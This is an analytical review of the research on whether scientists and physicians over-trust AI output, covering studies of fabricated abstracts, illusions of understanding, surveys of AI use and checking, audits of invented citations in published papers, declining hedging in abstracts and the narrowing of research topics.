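To find misplaced trust, researchers need texts they know to be false. *Hallucinated Evidence and Real-World Risk* (2026) tested physicians with such texts. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports that 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four abstracts generated by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made false claims with plausible explanations. Yesil calls the study a trial, but the paper's full title in JMIR's listing, *Generative Language Models Including ChatGPT*, describes a vignette study, in which the physicians said what they would do and no patients were involved.

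They would have acted on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio, the same kind of number that Goldman uses to measure how much a source's word is worth:

(31/40) / (23/40) ≈ 1.35

A ratio of 1 would mean that the physicians' decisions were unrelated to whether the abstracts were accurate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, so the results are consistent with anything from no ability to a modest ability to tell accurate abstracts from inaccurate ones. The interval may be too narrow if it treats the 80 ratings as independent, since each physician provided four of them.

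Half of the abstracts in the study were false, presumably a far higher share than doctors normally see. If only one AI abstract in 20 were false, and physicians acted on accurate and false abstracts at the same rates as in the study, their judgement would reduce the share of false abstracts by only about a quarter, from 5% of all abstracts to about 3.8% of those they acted on.

The physicians weren't necessarily careless. A doctor who has only an abstract and doesn't already know the answer can do little more than judge whether it sounds right. Yesil describes their willingness to act as "driven entirely by how persuasive the abstract felt". The physicians did rate the abstracts they would act on higher for accuracy, precision and structure. But they may have rated them more generously because they had already decided to act on them, so the ratings don't show what drove the decision.

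GPT-5 generated all the abstracts, so the study had no false abstracts written by people for comparison. The physicians might have accepted those just as readily, as the objection about textbooks and colleagues suggests.

#### When readers already have the facts

A false AI answer can influence people even when they have other information. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, people reviewed standardised information, received an AI reply that contained hallucinations, and then chose a medication. The hallucinations were more serious in some replies than in others. In the first of the paper's two studies, with 295 participants, more serious hallucinations changed how people understood a relation between risks.

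In both studies, the danger comes from false content. If the models were accurate, the physicians would have no fabricated abstracts to act on. The experiments therefore support the familiar worry about errors, which Messeri and Crockett share, but they don't test the claim that illusions of understanding would persist even when AI is accurate.

### Felt and actual understanding

To test whether relying on AI creates an illusion of understanding, researchers have to measure both how well readers think they understand something and how well they actually do. The illusion is the amount by which perceived understanding exceeds actual understanding, so it can grow even while actual understanding improves.

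Suppose people who read a journal's own summary of a paper expect to answer 5.5 out of 10 questions correctly but get 5. People who read a simpler AI summary expect to get 8 but get 6. The AI readers understand more, but they overestimate their scores by 2 points instead of 0.5.

For *From complexity to clarity* (2024), David Markowitz had GPT-4 write plain-language summaries of papers in *PNAS*, a major scientific journal, and compared them with the summaries the journal had published. The AI summaries were simpler, and people who read them understood the research better. The study neither confirms nor refutes the illusion of understanding, but it shows that a simple AI summary can give readers real understanding and not just the feeling of it. Readers of the AI summaries also found the scientists more credible and trustworthy, though less intelligent. Both versions described the same research,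 so the extra trust came from the writing rather than the evidence, and weak research would presumably have gained it too.

Two other studies had readers rate abstracts but didn't test what they had learned from them. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, one statement that participants rated was that the abstract allowed readers to grasp the essence of the research. This rating counted towards a comprehensiveness score, which was nearly the same for all three kinds of abstract (between 0.46 and 0.49) when participants didn't know who had written them, so readers felt about equally well informed by each kind. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists rated 60 human and AI abstracts for clarity, usefulness and credibility.

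*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller and Pierri, 2026) measured how accurately about 900 people answered questions about videos, some of them with an AI assistant. The assistant raised accuracy by 3–7% among people who had watched the relevant part of the video and by 27–35% among those who hadn't. Another assistant, designed to give false answers, lowered accuracy by up to 32%.

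The people who gained the most were answering questions about footage they had never seen. Messeri and Crockett would expect an illusion of understanding here, because these people had access to the answer without knowing the video. But they had the assistant while they answered, so their accuracy measures what a person and a tool can do together. To find out what the people themselves understood, the researchers would have had to test them again without the assistant.

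People may also misjudge how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries next to reviews by other users. They were sceptical of the AI and said they preferred the reviews, yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it first. These summaries weren't scientific either, and the mistake was about influence rather than understanding. Still, the result suggests that telling people to be sceptical may not be enough, because these participants already were. *First Impressions* proposes prompting users to think about how a summary has affected their judgement. Asking them to explain the topic in their own words might also work, since that was how Rozenblit and Keil got people to notice the gaps in their knowledge.

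These studies provide direct evidence for only one of the three illusions, the illusion of explanatory depth. That evidence comes from the older experiments, in which people overrated their own knowledge after hearing about scientists' knowledge, searching the internet or getting help from AI. AI syntheses seem likely to have the same effect, since they give people even easier access to explanations. But studies of search engines can't show how large the effect of AI syntheses is, or whether it is larger than the effect of a review by an expert.

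A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give one group an AI synthesis about a drug and another group an expert's review of the same length. Everyone would rate their understanding, put the text away and write an explanation, which pharmacologists would mark without knowing which text each person had read. Running the same test on pharmacologists from a different speciality would help answer Messeri and Crockett's question about expertise.

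### Do readers think AI is neutral?

The evidence on the illusion of objectivity is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite. If people thought of AI as a neutral judge, they might trust a text more when they know that AI wrote it. But in the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who knew the source trusted the AI-written abstracts least, though these readers knew machine learning well and may have been unusually alert to its faults. The participants in *First Impressions* also preferred what other users said.

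Trust differs from perceived neutrality, however. Someone can think a chatbot is unbiased but bad at its job. Akpinar and colleagues asked readers whether each abstract was "free from ideological or factual bias", but combined the answers with those to other questions in a single trust score. Separate results for that question would be more relevant here than the score.

Asking scientists directly may not reveal whether they treat AI as neutral. Few would agree that "AI has no point of view", but they might still behave as if it were true, for example by declaring a colleague's conflict of interest on a review panel while never asking what an AI reviewer tends to favour. An experiment that presented one-sided summaries under different labels would come closer to detecting this, because participants wouldn't have to state a general opinion about AI.

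### The illusion that reader experiments don't reach

None of these experiments provides evidence for the illusion of exploratory breadth. Participants judged abstracts, answered questions or made choices that the researchers had set. They did not have to come up with hypotheses, so the experiments could not show whether they would overlook any.

This illusion is also harder to study with individual readers, because it concerns what a whole field leaves out. A scientist who uses AI to choose among 2,300 approved drugs may know that she is ignoring surgery and diet. The problem would arise if everyone in her field made the same choice and the field came to treat approved drugs as the only options. Records of published research can show whether the range of topics is shrinking, but that alone wouldn't show that scientists are under an illusion. They might be aware of the narrowing and think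 it is worth the gain in speed, so someone would also have to ask them how much of the subject they believe they are covering.

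## What surveys and the published literature show about reliance on AI

To learn how often scientists rely on AI in their own work, and how often they check its output, researchers have mostly had to survey scientists or search published papers for traces that AI tools leave behind. Experiments on readers don't measure this, because they show what people do with a text a researcher gives them.

### What scientists report

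Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used some form of AI every day. The average reported saving was nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) states that this average covers only those who reported a net saving, so the average for all 637 is presumably lower.

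About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. That fits the validation bottleneck, but a backlog can also grow because a laboratory has lost a grant or a technician. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu points out that the survey didn't look at whether the waiting hypotheses were any good, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

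These scientists may also be keener on AI than most. They came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 93% of them used AI at least sometimes. In a 2025 global survey cited by Aiken and colleagues (2026), only 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Some of the gap between the two surveys is probably real growth, and some comes from asking different people in different countries. Only 27% of researchers in the global survey thought they had adequate training in the tools.

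### How much do they check?

Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, those thresholds are 42 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes.

It is hard to say whether that is a lot. In 42 minutes a scientist could rerun some code and compare a few numbers with their sources, but not read the ten papers behind a synthesis. The figures also cover only people who saved time overall, so they leave out anyone whose checking used up all the time AI saved.

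In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. They did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

This doesn't mean that two-thirds of the answers went unchecked. A scientist who opens the cited paper or runs the code leaves no record in the chat. Nor does a follow-up have to be a check, since asking for a shorter paragraph probably counts as a revision, and asking a model to check itself is a weak test anyway. (All three authors have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, just as most of the survey's authors work for Google.)

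So neither study measures how often scientists accept a claim from AI without checking it at all. Scientists might not remember doing this, or might not admit it.

### References to papers that don't exist

A reference to a non-existent paper is about the best evidence of unchecked reliance on AI found so far. Models sometimes make up references when asked for them, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) confirmed this for ten commercial models. Anyone who tries to open such a paper will find that it doesn't exist, so when a made-up reference appears in print, probably none of the authors, reviewers or editors tried.

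Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for such references among 111 million, taken from 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections consist of preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers. They went through these steps:

1. They looked up each title in two large databases of papers, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references.
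2. A language model removed items that probably weren't academic papers, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
4. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some real references still fail all four steps, for instance because a title is garbled or a journal is obscure, so Zhao and colleagues don't call any single reference invented. The unmatched share was fairly stable until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they treat that level as the ordinary error rate. They estimate invented references as the excess above it. The table gives the estimates for August 2025. It also shows how many fewer papers the affected papers' last-named authors had published by 2022 than similar papers' last-named authors had.

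| Collection | Share of references invented | Invented references that month | Fewer earlier papers by the last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 | 63% |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 | 73% |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27% |

The study's headline estimate is 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues examined a 10% sample and evidently scaled up the result.

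The rise in unmatched references comes mainly from papers in which only a small share of the references are unmatched. Papers in which at least half are unmatched have become only slightly more common, so a handful of junk papers can't explain the rise. Rates are highest in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers by one author or a small team. They are also higher in papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and invented references is 0.44, so AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

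#### How few are caught

arXiv moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check reference lists. The papers they reject contain invented references at several times the usual rate, probably because those papers also have other faults. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references still pass moderation.

They also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This could understate how many invented references journals catch, because the comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected for their references. Even so, peer review and editing seem to remove very few. The highest-impact journals had the lowest rates and the lowest-impact journals had the highest, but impact made no clear difference among the many journals in between.

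Some invented references are getting harder to detect because Google Scholar can list a non-existent article once a few papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if several papers appear to have cited the same title, so their method will miss an invented reference that other authors have copied.

### A second audit with much lower numbers

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. Healthcare Economist's *The rise in fabricated citations* (2026) quotes the main results. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

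The 56.9 must be the number of invented references per 10,000 papers rather than the number of affected papers, because the letter also reports that one paper in 277 was affected in early 2026, which is about 36 per 10,000. That works out to roughly 1.6 invented references per affected paper.

Both audits found a steep rise in invented references, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. With about 39 checked references per paper, the letter's rate for late 2025 works out to one invented reference in about 7,700. Zhao and colleagues estimate one in 370 for the same database in August 2025, about 20 times as high.

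Most of this gap probably comes from how the audits define their targets. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed database gives each paper. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's, and many presumably carried none. This exclusion makes the letter's count far too low as an estimate of the total. The count should include few false alarms, since CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the system was right about 91% of the time when it flagged something.

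Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high, because it includes anything that has made references harder to match since 2022. If authors now cite more reports or very recent preprints that the databases haven't picked up, those references would inflate it. But there would have to be a lot of them to explain the 20-fold gap between the two estimates. The true rate in PubMed Central is probably well above the letter's, though on either estimate few readers would find an invented reference in a typical paper.

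Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged are still in the literature without a correction.

#### Did AI cause the rise?

Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. According to Practical Neurology, the possible causes they mention include careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell ready-made papers to people who want publications.

The case that language models produced most of these references is still quite strong. The rate was flat before ChatGPT and rose afterwards, the rise is larger where AI writing is more common, and models are known to make this kind of mistake. But paper mills use language models too, and a mill that pads a fake paper with invented references isn't trusting the model, because it doesn't care whether the references are real. Topaz and colleagues found only one or two invented references in 91% of the affected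 papers, and Zhao and colleagues also found them thinly spread. That looks more like ordinary authors accepting a few suggested references without opening them, though a mill that copies most of its references from real papers could produce the same pattern.

The findings about inexperienced authors also have more than one explanation. Newcomers may rely on AI more, or they may rely on it just as much but know too little of the literature to notice a title that looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues also report that, by 2025, researchers with affected papers had caught up with others in the number of papers they published, and connect this with AI. But many people who had published little by 2022 were at the start of their careers, and their output would have grown even without AI.

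#### What an invented reference can't tell us

It would be useful to work backwards from invented references to the amount of unchecked reliance. Roughly,

share of references invented = share taken from AI unchecked × rate at which AI invents them

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are invented. If researchers used models that make up 20% of their references, about 1.4% of all references would have come from AI without being checked, but the share would be 27% if they used a system that searches first and makes up only 1%. Nobody knows which systems they used, so the estimate is consistent with very little unchecked reliance or a great deal.

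The formula also shows why invented references could become rarer without scientists becoming more careful. If journals adopt programs that look up every cited title and delete the ones they can't find, invented references will disappear even if authors still don't read what they cite.

Invented references are an even poorer guide to false claims. Suppose a paper says the hypothetical blood-pressure drug works in people with severe kidney disease, and cites the hospital's trial, which included no such patients. The reference passes both audits because the trial exists. Zhao and colleagues think misused real references like this one are more common than invented ones, but there is no reliable way yet to detect them at scale. A true sentence may also have an invented reference, if the author knew the fact and asked a model for something to cite.

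Papers with invented references also tend to cite more prominent scientists in their valid references than similar papers do. When the invented references name real people, those people tend to be more prominent too. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI also suggested many of the valid references, but inexperienced authors may prefer to cite famous scientists even without help from AI.

### Fewer hedging words

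If scientists let a model write or edit their abstracts, the wording could change. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) split 44,946 papers from four machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 into those from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The frequency of ten hedging words in the abstracts, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. The frequency of assertive words such as "prove", "show" and "outperform" hardly changed (9.29 before and 9.25 after).

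The drop is small in absolute terms. The average abstract in the collection has 177 words, so there was about one hedging word for every three abstracts before ChatGPT and one for every four afterwards. Most abstracts contained no hedging words in either period.

Jang and colleagues argue that if researchers had become bolder, assertive words would also have increased. They think the pattern fits language models removing cautious wording. That is possible, and it agrees with tests in which models raised the certainty of scientific findings more often than they lowered it. But a field could also drop "may" because fashions changed, without writing "prove" more often. The journal *Science* had been using fewer hedging words since 1997, long before these models existed. Because Jang and colleagues compare one average from before ChatGPT with one from after it, their figures can't show whether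 the fall was already under way.

The subject matter changed too. If more of the later papers report higher benchmark scores and fewer offer tentative explanations of why something works, hedging words will become less common even if every author is as careful as before. Some of the ten words also aren't always hedges, since an object can "appear" in an image. A change in the mix of conferences can't fully explain the fall, because hedging fell at both conferences that have papers from before and after ChatGPT (by 31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR).

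Stock phrases are a better sign that authors used AI to write their papers. For example, "Existing methods often" became about ten times as common. But Jang and colleagues didn't identify which papers used AI. Comparing hedging in papers with and without such phrases, from the same conference and year, would test their explanation more directly. Newer models may provide another test, because GPT-6-astra adds qualifications when researchers ask it to revise their papers for peer review. If AI editing caused the decline in hedging, hedging could start to rise again as authors switch to models like that one.

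Even if AI did cause abstracts to hedge less, that wouldn't show they had become less accurate, because a model might have removed a "may" that the evidence never called for. Checking their accuracy would require comparing each paper's claims with its results.

### A narrower range of topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024; final version published in *Nature* in January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. They then compared how widely the papers that used AI and those that didn't were spread across topics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower.

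The collection goes back decades, so much of the AI in it is older machine learning, such as programs that classify images or predict the properties of a material. Those programs need large datasets, which only some topics have, whereas a chatbot that summarises papers can help with almost any topic. Sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* quotes one of the researchers, Fengli Xu, as saying that few hands go up when Xu asks an audience who could use AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, but 80 to 90% say they could use a junior PhD student. Language models might therefore narrow science less than the earlier tools did, or they might narrow it differently, by suggesting similar ideas to everyone.

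Scientists may also choose the topic first and the tool second. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with the company's model. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the study found scientists use AI most where the model already does well, rather than on the problems they say are hardest. If AI works best on well-studied problems and people use it there, papers that use AI will cluster around those problems even if nobody has changed topic because of it. Differences in who adopts AI may also explain the career benefits, since a well-funded group in a popular field is more likely to adopt it early and would probably have published more and attracted more citations without it.

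In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most scientists said that AI was broadening research agendas in their fields, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If those fields are in fact narrowing, the belief that they are broadening is close to the illusion of exploratory breadth that Messeri and Crockett describe. But the survey and the study that produced the 4.6% figure cover different people and mostly different tools, so the difference between their results is not enough to show that scientists have this illusion.

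Language models could plausibly affect what scientists study, since Liao, Shan and Chatterji found that scientists exploring research directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Those working on a specific question usually bring their own idea and ask for comments. Researchers could test for an effect by following the same scientists before and after they start using AI. This would remove some of the differences between users and non-users, but scientists may start using AI because they already plan to change direction. A funder could avoid that problem by randomly choosing which willing laboratories get an AI system first, then comparing the range of projects the laboratories start over the next year or two.
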